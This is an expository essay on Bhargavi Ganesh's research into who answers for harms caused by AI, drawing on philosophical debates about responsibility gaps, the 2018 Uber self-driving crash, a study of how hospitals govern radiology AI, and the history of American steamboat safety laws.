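# Bhargavi Ganesh on Responsibility for AI and the Lessons of Past Regulation

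## Bhargavi Ganesh's career and the problem of responsibility gaps

Bhargavi Ganesh is a researcher in AI governance, the study of the laws, standards and internal procedures that steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. She studies who should answer for the harm when an AI system goes wrong, and what kind of rules would hold them to account. The Wharton Accountable AI Lab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, lists her as a postdoctoral researcher, a post she took up after her doctorate at the University of Edinburgh (2021 to 2026). Ganesh describes her focus as how far governance allows the people and firms involved to be "proactively responsible" for what AI does to individuals and society. She is at least as interested in whether anyone had the job of preventing the damage as in who is to blame afterwards, which is the question courts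 and newspapers tend to take up.

### From consumer finance to AI

Ganesh came to AI from economic policy. According to her biography, she studied economics at New York University (2012 to 2016) and took a master's degree in computational analysis and public policy at the University of Chicago (2018 to 2020). Before her doctorate, she worked for non-profit research organisations and government institutions in the United States. An early doctoral profile, the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Bhargavi Ganesh*, mentions research on how housing policies affected marginalised groups, and later work on the problems automated decisions cause for consumer protection in finance. A later doctoral profile, Purdue University's *Bhargavi Ganesh*, adds that she used statistics and data science to measure how consumer finance policy affected the same groups.

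That background helps explain why Ganesh's later writing is concerned with decision subjects, the people an AI system helps make decisions about, who are often not its users and cannot opt out. For example, someone turned down by a lender's algorithm did not choose the algorithm and often cannot avoid it by going to another lender.

At Edinburgh she had two supervisors, Stuart Anderson in informatics and Shannon Vallor in philosophy. The project began under the title *A Responsibility Framework for Governing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. By the time of the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Who's Responsible Anyway*, it had become a comparison of top-down governance, the rules that legislators and regulators set, with bottom-up governance, the practices that organisations and professions build for themselves. It also treated governance as a form of innovation, which needs design, testing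 and revision like any other. If a first law is a kind of prototype, its flaws are a reason to revise it but a poor reason not to pass it. Ganesh made roughly that case at Design Informatics' *BRAID x IDI Hybrid Seminar*, against the fear that imperfect regulation will suppress technology.

Ganesh also worked with government during her doctorate. She contributed to case studies of medical AI and autonomous vehicles for a £2.3 million project on governance and regulation, one of the "nodes" of a trustworthy autonomous systems programme run by the British public research funder, UK Research and Innovation. Vallor was a co-investigator on the node, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. From January to May 2023, Ganesh held a fellowship that produced a policy report for the British government. She also spent six months as an intern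 in the AI assurance team of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, since renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. According to MMI's *Dr. Bhargavi Ganesh, PhD*, a biography from a credit counselling organisation, she also advised the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on its policy priorities during the doctorate.

### The responsibility gap

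In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, set out the problem from which all this work starts. He began with a condition that most people accept, that we can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had other courses of action open to her.

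Ordinary machines satisfy this condition through the operating manual. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and whoever uses it as specified takes over control and, with it, responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The same rule applies to a candle, even though it needs no written manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

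Learning machines upset the arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the terrain it crosses, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover chose its route using data it gathered after landing. In a second example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift's maker might be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will settle at the best possible level, and still have had no way of predicting this wait. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while in use, so engineers can't eliminate all its mistakes without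 stopping it from learning.

Matthias concludes from this that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He thinks it would be unjust to blame someone anyway and unrealistic to give up the machines. The remaining option is to treat these cases like accidents that are nobody's fault, where society carries the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance.

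The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody had control". He concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers, and this concession seems larger than he allows. A firm that cannot foresee a particular mistake may know very well that mistakes of that kind will happen, and it fully controls the decision to sell or deploy. Matthias answers that a statistical forecast does not rule out error and so does not help with responsibility, and that a safer kind of machine may not exist. But regulators hold drug companies to account for the rate of side effects, even though the rate is all the companies know.

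In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the philosophers who have since written about the gaps into those who doubt that they exist, those who accept them without much worry, and those who think they matter. The definition has also changed. The survey *Responsibility gaps* describes a mismatch between how much responsibility can be attributed to anyone under leading theories and how much people strongly intuit that someone should bear.

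Ganesh shares the worry about responsibility gaps but defines them more practically. *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* (Ganesh, 2024) describes a responsibility gap as an outcome whose burden falls on society while no one ultimately faces the consequences. By this definition, a gap can open even when a company had control, if no institution held it accountable. Ganesh compares the risks that AI companies push onto others with smog. Her definition departs from Matthias's, and her case for regulation depends on that difference, because a legislature can do more about a missing institution than about an unpredictable algorithm.

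### Many hands, and the nearest pair

Even when people had control over an outcome, it can be difficult to assign responsibility if many people and firms contributed to it. This is known as the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum described it in a 1996 article on computing, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives had taken part in its development that it became hard to tell what any key individual was accountable for.

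Sometimes people instead quickly blame the wrong person, or only one of those responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that they should have left running. But the control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the indirect reading misled them.

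One crash illustrates all three ideas. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, driving itself with a backup driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Nobody had programmed the software to misclassify her, so Matthias's responsibility gap could arise here. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and left the driver to respond.

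She was looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but the contributing factors it listed illustrate the problem of many hands. Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers inadequately, and had not properly addressed automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Arizona's transport department had overseen the testing too loosely. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment.

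Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer had told the judge that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

The case does not fit any of the three ideas neatly. Uber knew that its software was unfinished and would fail in some situations, so it could have foreseen this kind of error, if not this particular one. The driver also bore real fault, since the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it if she had been paying attention. But the investigators also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and her employer should have planned for it. Elish's idea therefore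 applies in a weaker form, because the driver took the criminal consequences of a failure that was partly hers but that several organisations had helped to produce.

The crash is also relevant to Matthias's argument. He considered having a human expert check the machine and take responsibility for it, but rejected the idea because a machine with an expert always at its side would be pointless. Uber had adopted something close to this remedy. Elish distrusts it for a different reason, arguing that people are bad at taking over in an emergency after long stretches with nothing to do.

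### Governance as a bridge

Matthias ended by calling for a way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation, but did not say what the legislation should contain. Ganesh took up the legislative half of the problem in *The Role of Governance in Bridging AI Responsibility Gaps*, a 2023 paper for the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Montréal, which claims that governance can bridge such gaps. AAAI's *AIES 2023 Program* (2023) lists the paper among the student contributions of 8 August, as a lightning talk and a poster, so it is better read as a statement of a research programme than as a finished proof.

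In the 2024 report, Ganesh argues that new technologies created responsibility gaps long before AI, and that regulation played a key part in filling them. Her examples include steamboats, air pollution, airline safety, harmful drugs and financial crises. Regulators therefore already have experience assigning liability among many contributors. She describes what is now called "responsible AI" as largely a set of design changes that some companies made after a few successful activist campaigns. People harmed by an AI system still have no reliable way to get it improved or obtain a remedy. She grants that AI makes some of this harder, for example because open-source development obscures where in the supply chain a harm began.

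"Bridging" a responsibility gap can mean two things. A rule might simply name someone to pay or take the blame. Matthias would call that unjust wherever the person lacked control, and it can create a moral crumple zone by law. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish points out that this has not changed for decades, while automation has taken over much of the flying. A rule can also create control where there was little, by requiring someone to look for a danger and prepare for it in advance.

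After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended rules of this second sort. It asked Arizona to require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit. A company that had filed such a plan could hardly claim afterwards that it had not foreseen a distracted driver. Ganesh's claim is most convincing when it refers to rules like these. Whether they work in practice is a historical question, and she acknowledges that policymakers who rely on precedent may repeat old failures or attend only to the harms that older rules could already address.

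### The main works

Ganesh has written much of her work with others, and the evidence differs from piece to piece.

- *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It* (2022), with Anderson and Vallor, draws lessons for AI from a single historical case, steamboat accidents. It won the best paper award at that year's We Robot conference.
- *Artificial intelligence and the imperative of responsibility* (2023), a handbook chapter by Vallor and Ganesh, is a philosophical argument with historical illustrations. They treat responsibility as a practice of social care, in which those who hold power respond to the people vulnerable to it.
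- *The Role of Governance in Bridging AI Responsibility Gaps* (2023), which she wrote alone, evaluates the AI governance measures then emerging, using ideas from several disciplines.
- *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* (2024), also hers alone, relies on other scholars' histories and on structured, focused comparison, a method from political science that puts the same questions to several historical cases. It came out in July 2024 but describes the state of affairs in March 2023.
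- *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (2025), by Ganesh, Daniel Schiff and Anderson, rests on interviews with 22 healthcare practitioners in the United States and Britain who had experience of governing AI in radiology.

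## Responsibility as social care, and how hospitals divide responsibility for AI

Ganesh's case for governance is easier to make if responsibility does not depend on control in the way Matthias assumed. She and Vallor offered such an account of responsibility in their 2023 handbook chapter. The abstract, which Ganesh reprints in *Publications*, outlines the argument, and later work by Ganesh or Vallor supplies some of the reasoning behind it.

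### Responsibility as a practice of care

Vallor and Ganesh start from the claim that present-day AI systems lack the kind of agency that can bear responsibility, so it makes no sense to hold the software to account. They also claim that organisations use these systems in ways that give people new powers over one another. For example, a hospital that buys a tool for sorting scans by urgency gains a new way to decide which patient waits. Vallor and Ganesh argue that such powers do not easily fit existing moral and legal practices, and they take this misfit to be the problem that others call a responsibility gap.

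They then describe responsibility as a practice of social care towards whoever is vulnerable to one's power. They reject two common views of it, as a fact about a person that an inquiry can uncover after an accident and as a list of criteria that a person must meet, such as Matthias's conditions for control. In the case of the sorting tool, their account would make the hospital's managers responsible because patients are vulnerable to what the managers do with it, whether or not anyone could have foreseen a particular mistake.

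The last step of the argument relies on people's ability to extend a practice to new situations. When a new power appears and nobody yet has the job of using it with care, society has a moral and political reason to create that job. Vallor and Ganesh claim that this happened with steamboats, consumer finance and the environment, and that AI is the latest case. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, cite the chapter and describe two ways to assign responsibility. Governance can assign duties and offices in advance to people who will have to answer for them, or it can divide the causal, moral and legal responsibility after a harm.

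*Find the Gap* (2024), by Vallor and the Edinburgh philosopher Tillmann Vierkant, offers an answer to readers who side with Matthias and ask why a lack of control no longer excuses anyone. Ganesh was not involved in the paper, but it cites the chapter and also bases responsibility on vulnerability. Vallor and Vierkant point out that people have less self-knowledge and self-control than philosophers used to assume. Hunger, tiredness and hidden biases seem to sway people's decisions, and people often invent their reasons afterwards, though the two acknowledge that some of these experimental findings are disputed. If a lack of knowledge and control were enough to cancel responsibility, it would also cancel much of ordinary human responsibility.

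Vallor and Vierkant think we are still right to hold each other responsible, because doing so makes people better at being responsible. They compare this to being a competent mountain biker, which also takes constant upkeep. People maintain their responsibility through feedback from others, and much of that feedback consists of resentment from the person harmed and shame in the person who did the harm. A responsible agent therefore has to be someone whom other people's reactions can affect.

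In Vallor and Vierkant's main example, a clinician misses a diagnosis, leaving the patient disabled, and cannot explain the mistake even in hindsight. Both still know that the clinician has to answer for it. In a second version, the patient uploads lab results to an autonomous system, which makes the same error. The only medical professional involved occasionally checks samples of the system's output. The checker, the data scientists and the software engineers are all equally remote from the patient, and none of them has an obvious duty to face her. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, meaning that nobody has a relationship of trust with the injured person while being exposed in turn to her response.

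Vallor and Vierkant change the example to show that ignorance is not the cause. Suppose the checker had also invented, built and deployed the system alone. She would understand the error no better, yet she would clearly have to answer for it. They conclude that the trouble comes from many hands being involved. But the example is less decisive than they suggest, because the lone inventor also has far more control than the checker did over the system's design and the decision to release it. Her greater control could equally explain why she must answer for the error.

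The two authors are more persuasive about what fails to close the gap. They describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger after the company has automated its rebooking. The agent officially answers to the customer, but she has no information the passenger lacks and no power to change anything. The passenger cannot fairly be angry with her, and both of them know it. Having a person answer for an automated process therefore achieves little unless that person has some power over the outcome. Regulators can use this to test any rule that requires a "human in the loop".

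### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener denies that there is a responsibility gap. Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology who edited the handbook containing Vallor and Ganesh's chapter, thinks harm from AI leaves us with too many responsible people.

Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. Others can properly ask an answerable person to justify what she did. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the child's family. Kiener infers that the driver owes them an account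 of what happened, even if he can only say that he took every care and it was not enough. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, and admits that the argument is not conclusive.

He then applies the same two conditions to a self-driving car that skids in fog. An engineer called Carol designed the software, which occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear road and speeds up. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. Neither fault would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both contributed to it and both had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The same goes for testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulatory staff whose work played a part. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, but it does not remove it. Kiener excuses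 only people whose work had no actual effect, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that never came into operation.

This abundance creates a dilemma. Nobody has the means to question everyone involved, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener's view conflicts with the chapter in theory. He holds that responsibility exists once certain conditions are met, whereas Vallor and Ganesh deny that a list of conditions can capture it. In practice their views are much closer. Kiener writes that when responsibility is abundant "we cannot use what we have", and a patient in that position still meets nobody who answers to her, which is a gap by Ganesh's more practical definition. On either view, some institution has to decide who comes forward to answer to the patient.

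Kiener's account also requires obligations to exist before the harm occurs. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general duty to guard against its usual risks, plus more specific duties that fit their role. A lorry driver's specific duties are well settled, but when someone runs a new kind of software, another person usually has to write those duties first, a task that Vallor and Ganesh assign to governance.

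Vallor and Vierkant, who published three months before Kiener, objected to his earlier proposal that suitable people could make themselves responsible for harm from AI simply by declaring it. They argued that it does not fully explain why it matters who the responsible person is. The objection seems to apply to his later paper too, since twenty answerable strangers may be little more use to an injured patient than none if she never trusted any of them. Kiener has since given volunteering a more modest role. Someone who steps forward permits others to hold her answerable, which removes the unfairness of singling her out.

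### Who pays, and who takes the blame

A patient disabled by a misdiagnosis may need money more than an explanation. The survey *Responsibility gaps* lists compensation, along with apologies and explanations, among the things people may struggle to get. A duty of care towards the patient does not determine who owes her the money.

Vallor and Vierkant have a partial reply. They treat legal liability and moral responsibility as separate tools, and argue that the law can close only part of the gap. They think that if an autonomous vehicle drove through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, a corporate fine that blamed no individual would not satisfy the victims. Vallor and Vierkant would still blame people for culpable design or use. Where no one is to blame, the people behind the system can still owe an apology, a remedy or a change in how they work. But they concede that they have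 a precise diagnosis and only an incomplete idea of the solution. Kiener goes further and doubts that we would need blame under a fair scheme of answerability, unless the questioning revealed that someone was at fault.

None of this determines who pays, so the objection holds against care on its own. Compensation has to come from liability law, insurance or a public fund. The idea of care can still help in judging these arrangements. For example, a no-fault fund could pay the patient promptly but give the people who control the tool no new reason to be careful.

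In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, Vallor (2023) told a US Senate committee that it is unjust to subject people in a democracy to powers that are in no way answerable to them. She added that corporations have no conscience, so it is useless to argue with them or shame them, and that lawmakers should instead change their rewards and penalties. She blames the failure to make AI safe and fair on democratic institutions that neglected to govern, rather than on technology companies. She compares this to a dog chasing a child on a bicycle, where she would blame the owner who left it off the leash rather than the dog.

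The comparison is too lenient on companies. People are vulnerable to the power companies hold, and the executives who decide to release a product have consciences. Still, the testimony helps explain why a theory about care leads to an argument for regulation. A company can't feel shame as a person does, so penalties have to restrain it instead.

### The radiology study

Hospitals are a demanding place to test these ideas because medicine already has clear roles and a strong tradition of professional duty. Medicine also has several layers of governance. The Food and Drug Administration in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in Britain govern from the top down by setting the tests a medical device must pass before it goes on sale. Hospital committees and professional societies write their own procedures and guidelines from the bottom up.

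AI makes the boundary between the two harder to maintain. A tool's accuracy depends on its training data, so a product with regulatory approval may perform poorly on a particular hospital's patients. Its accuracy can also decline over time, so someone has to keep checking it after the purchase, and regulators have little oversight of how clinicians use these tools.

Ganesh and colleagues wanted to know how hospitals divided responsibility for AI. Ganesh interviewed 22 people between March 2024 and March 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Eight were radiologists and eight were medical physicists or clinical scientists, whom the paper groups as radiation oncologists. The others were three clinical researchers, two people from industry and a former regulator. Half worked in the United States and half in Britain, and together they represented 15 institutions. Ganesh recruited them through professional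 contacts, conferences, social media and other participants' recommendations.

She then coded the transcripts, labelling passages by theme so that she could compare them. She worked back and forth between the interviews and existing theories of responsibility and governance, a method called abductive thematic analysis. Her co-authors suggested changes to the labels after two pilot interviews, and one of them later reviewed two more interviews chosen at random, one from each country. The final scheme had five families of codes, 36 sub-codes and 144 codes. Ganesh did the coding alone, which the authors list as a possible source of bias. Her questions came partly from the literature on responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones, so it is unsurprising that she found signs of both.

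The sample is small and uneven. The abstract describes all 22 participants as having experience of AI governance, but the paper's breakdown lists six with no governance role. All but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to be well funded and quick to adopt new technology. Only three of the British participants worked at comparable centres. The authors report with some surprise that hospitals' approaches varied as widely in Britain, with its national health service, as in the United States. But they were mostly comparing American teaching hospitals with more ordinary British ones, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of country from that of hospital type.

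### Final responsibility and the monitoring job

Almost all participants thought the clinician who uses an AI tool is ultimately responsible for what happens to the patient. They usually named whoever had signed the report, acted on it or made a decision with the tool. Some gave legal liability as the reason, and others mentioned professional norms, duties to patients or vendors' refusal to accept responsibility. A few named the hospital or thought the vendor should share responsibility. One British clinical scientist thought nobody should be responsible if everyone had done their best in good faith, which is close to Matthias's position.

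Participants were less certain about tools that work with less supervision. A few American radiologists said they would have to look to the car industry to see how the law might treat such tools. The Tempe crash is a discouraging precedent for them, since prosecutors charged only the driver.

Participants commonly said that radiology staff lacked adequate training in AI. Ganesh and colleagues therefore see a danger of moral crumple zones, in which clinicians answer for results they neither understand nor control. The inference is reasonable, but the paper does not report a case in which a clinician was blamed for a tool's failure. Its most detailed incident concerns extra work. A British radiologist had heard of a physician who trusted an AI alert about a brain haemorrhage over a radiologist's opinion that there was none, and who made the radiologist telephone a specialist at another hospital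 in the middle of the night.

Nobody had as ready an answer about who should monitor a tool's performance over time. Some participants thought each department should do it, and others preferred the National Health Service (NHS) or an independent body. One American radiologist's hospital trusted vendors to report on their own products because it lacked the resources to check. A British clinical scientist saw little point in planning "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is". Another British participant said that hospitals put so much effort into approving a tool that later monitoring becomes an afterthought, whereas a human member of staff would face audits and appraisals.

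This contrast is the study's most useful contribution to the philosophical argument. Clinicians already had a practice of answering for diagnoses, and they extended it to AI almost automatically. No such practice existed for monitoring software whose accuracy changes, and several hospitals had not yet created one. That fits Vallor and Ganesh's claim that people have to build responsible agency when a new power arrives. It also counts against relying on Kiener's role-based duties, because the participants could not say whose role monitoring was.

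However, the interviews cannot settle the philosophical question, because they record what practitioners believe about responsibility. Matthias could accept all of these findings and still insist that a clinician without control is not truly responsible. Ganesh also did not interview any patients, whose vulnerability defines responsibility on the social care view. A few participants did raise the patient's position. One British hospital had patients on its governance panel, and a British radiologist suggested that hospitals should ask for explicit consent before using AI in someone's care.

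### Volunteers and the limits of local governance

Where hospitals had AI committees, motivated staff had usually started them. Ganesh and colleagues call these staff governance entrepreneurs, after the "policy entrepreneurs" of political science, who put their own time and reputation into a policy they hope will succeed. Many did the work unpaid, and some hospitals relied on medical students or residents, who would soon move on. Medical physicists and clinical scientists were prominent among those pushing for formal rules. Several felt that senior managers overlooked them when buying AI, even though checking equipment was part of their job.

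The philosophy paper *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes something similar, "shared responsibilization", in which people take on the responsibility that a gap leaves unclaimed. The radiology interviews suggest that this is fragile when it depends on goodwill. Some British volunteers paid for their work with short-term grants from charities or fellowships, and a hospital without such enthusiasts may have no governance at all. "AI is the Wild West in medicine," said one American medical physicist, whose hospital was still drafting its policy.

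The committees also differed in how much power they had. Some acted as gatekeepers and required a tool to pass several rounds of review, while others mainly asked applicants to document their case better. A member of one American committee said that if it refused too forcefully, colleagues would find a way around it. Under procurement law, British committees could score a vendor's evidence but had no real way to test the product on their own patients' data. Some hospitals ran new tools in "shadow mode", where the software processes real cases in the background while staff measure its performance, but several participants said manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods.

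Participants wanted fewer, clearer guidelines, because so many regulators and professional bodies had issued competing ones. They also wanted better training. One clinical scientist described a radiologist who had deployed several tools believing that a CE mark, the European sign of regulatory conformity, meant they would work on the hospital's own data. An American radiologist asked for an AI equivalent of *Consumer Reports*, the product-testing magazine, with neutral data on how each algorithm performs in use. Fear of liability and damage to reputation discourages hospitals from sharing that information, so rules meant to hold someone responsible for harm can also make it harder to learn about harm.

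Participants wanted both standard guidance from above and governance suited to their own patients, and these aims can conflict. Ganesh and colleagues note that mandatory national rules could stop a hospital from adapting to its local population, while leaving everything to hospitals would favour those with money and expertise. They had no access to staff from poorly resourced hospitals, so their evidence on this inequality comes from what participants had heard from colleagues elsewhere.

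Dividing the work would ease the conflict. A central body could monitor tools across many hospitals and might notice harms too rare for one hospital to detect, while each hospital tested new purchases on its own data. The authors suggest central monitoring, perhaps subsidised by vendors, and grants for hospitals that cannot afford a committee. They accept that this would make AI more expensive, when many hospitals are buying it to save money. But careless adoption also causes problems. At one British hospital, managers introduced a stroke detection tool without consulting the people who would use it, and some of those users turned it off.

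## Steamboat explosions and the use of regulatory history

The hospitals in Ganesh's interviews had bought AI tools before anyone had decided who should keep checking them. American steamboats went through a similar period in the nineteenth century, with far deadlier results. Congress needed three Acts over 33 years to build a lasting inspection system. Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor use this history to argue that governments already know a good deal about regulating unfamiliar and dangerous technologies.

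### Why the boilers burst

According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning while they loaded so that the boat could leave without waiting to build up steam. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level fell, the fire heated the exposed metal until it weakened.

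Engineers on the rivers knew that explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, but they didn't know why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then blew up. Another was that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. Many people blamed the engineers, who might have trained for only three months and had a reputation for drunkenness. Ganesh points out that the wrecks often destroyed the evidence. Newspapers filled the gap with sensational stories.

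In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved both theories by showing that water did not break down into gases inside a boiler and that adding water to hot, dry steam lowered the pressure. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

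Few people on the rivers heard about the Institute's findings, which it published in its journal and in only 500 further copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000, and Langlois and colleagues treat that year as a turning point in popular understanding.

### The Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871

Alabama passed a steamboat inspection law in 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws did little because each applied only to travel within one state.

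On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded as it left Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first Steamboat Act that July. The act required owners to have an inspector's certificate that the hull was sound and the boilers safe. Federal district judges appointed the inspectors, who had to understand steamboats but could have no financial interest in building them.

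According to Keith Lindsey's law review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), one problem was that Congress never defined a safe boiler or said how many lifeboats were "suitable", so each inspector decided for himself. Another was that judges struggled to find good inspectors, since most people who understood steamboats made money from them.

At least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson on 28 July 1852. The steamboat was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and had been racing another boat. Lindsey infers from the acquittal of the *Henry Clay*'s officers that it had a valid licence, which means an inspector had thought two lifeboats enough.

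Congress passed the second Act 33 days later. It specified which materials boilermakers could use and required a hydrostatic test, in which inspectors fill a boiler with water under pressure to find weaknesses. Pilots and engineers needed licences for the first time, and boats had to carry a set number of lifeboats. Some of the new measures did not work as intended. The Treasury introduced a controversial device, the Evans patent safety guard, which Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, treats as a failure of scientific technology.

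The second Act left much of the enforcement to local officials. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. By one estimate, over 1,700 died. The boat was grossly overloaded, and its crew had talked a boilermaker into patching a boiler that needed more extensive repairs.

Lindsey argues that by this time lawbreaking caused more accidents than weak laws did, so the Act of 1871 focused on enforcement. It placed inspection under a central authority, the Steamboat Inspection Service, although Bernhardt dates the service to 1852. The Act also extended licensing to captains and mates and let inspectors limit passenger numbers. The US Coast Guard does this work today.

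### Whether the Acts made steamboats safer

The historian John G. Burke gave an influential account of these events in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). In his telling, public anger at the deaths and pressure from scientists slowly overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe.

Langlois and colleagues doubt that the unregulated system was failing. They combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crews had travelled. Averaging their yearly figures gives one explosion per 20 million miles travelled in the late 1820s, and one per 120 million in the five years up to 1852. Builders had steadily improved the machinery, for example with the "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boilers while a boat was docked and spread widely just before the second Act.

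The 1852 Act still seems to have helped. In the next five years there was one explosion for every 420 million miles, and Langlois and colleagues credit the Act with a dramatic initial effect. They find no such effect for the 1838 Act. In their yearly figures, the explosion rate fell by about half from the five years before that Act to the five years after it, but better machinery could explain the drop. Lindsey concedes in a footnote that the 1838 Act may have succeeded by its own standard, because its title mentions only "better" security for passengers' lives.

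None of these laws could remove the rocks, sandbars, sunken trees and other river hazards that, according to Paskoff in *Troubled Waters*, caused more steamboat disasters than anything else.

The evidence therefore supports detailed regulation, but less strongly than Burke's account suggests. Langlois and colleagues suspect that the government improved safety more by funding and publicising research than by making rules. Funding and publicising research is also governance, so their suspicion weakens Ganesh's argument less than it first appears to.

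### The 2022 paper

In *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It*, Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor use the steamboat case to challenge the idea that AI needs entirely new governance tools. This account of the paper is based on a summary by Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures, *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, and on Design Informatics' abstract for a later seminar.

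Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor argue that regulation works by trial and error. Steamboat rules changed along with the boats and the people who ran them, whereas sceptics imagine a government passing a single law and then living with the result. The three authors conclude that existing tools and current proposals could do much to make AI safe if governments coordinated them. They also take the steamboat case to suggest that AI needs independent government auditors and that licensing could be useful. But they expect AI to require some new approaches, to avoid creating perverse market incentives or worsening imbalances of power.

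The history supports these recommendations unevenly. The 1838 Act illustrates both the case for independent inspectors and the difficulty of finding them. Independent AI auditors are also hard to find, since many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Licensing and the boiler tests both arrived in 1852, just before explosions fell sharply, so their effects are hard to separate.

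The paper's last lesson is about differences between countries. Britain drew on American efforts when it passed comprehensive steamboat laws, while the United States borrowed engineering standards and penalties for inspectors from Britain and France. The authors infer that countries with competing approaches to AI regulation can learn from one another, and that no single approach has to prevail.

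Ganesh later developed the paper's main idea under the name "governance as innovation." Judged as innovation, steamboat regulation was revised often but rarely tested to see whether it worked. Congress acted after famous disasters, and as late as 1949 a leading historian of the steamboat complained that nobody had the mileage figures to calculate how dangerous travel had been. A government that wants to treat its first AI law as a prototype would need to decide beforehand what to measure.

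### From one case to a method

A single case can't show whether steamboats were unusual. In her 2024 policy report, Ganesh used structured, focused comparison to study how governance emerges in response to new technology. Her cases were British regulation of steamboats, civil aviation, medicines, air pollution and finance.

Her questions draw on the historian Peter Maust's 2012 dissertation about American steamboat policy, which sorted the government's responses into four categories: collecting information, testing inventions (as in the Franklin Institute's experiments), imposing legal penalties, and regulating comprehensively (as in the 1852 Act). Ganesh also asked what each law was for and what its opponents said. Her answers for aviation and medicines illustrate the method.

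| Question | Civil aviation | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws? | Air navigation rules of 1919, then joint international efforts | Acts of 1941 and 1968, and later regulations |
| What was the aim? | Public confidence in air travel | Restricting advertising and false claims of benefit |
| What did opponents say? | Rules threatened innovation, and standards for private pilots were too strict | Newspapers feared losing advertising, and supporters of alternative medicine objected |
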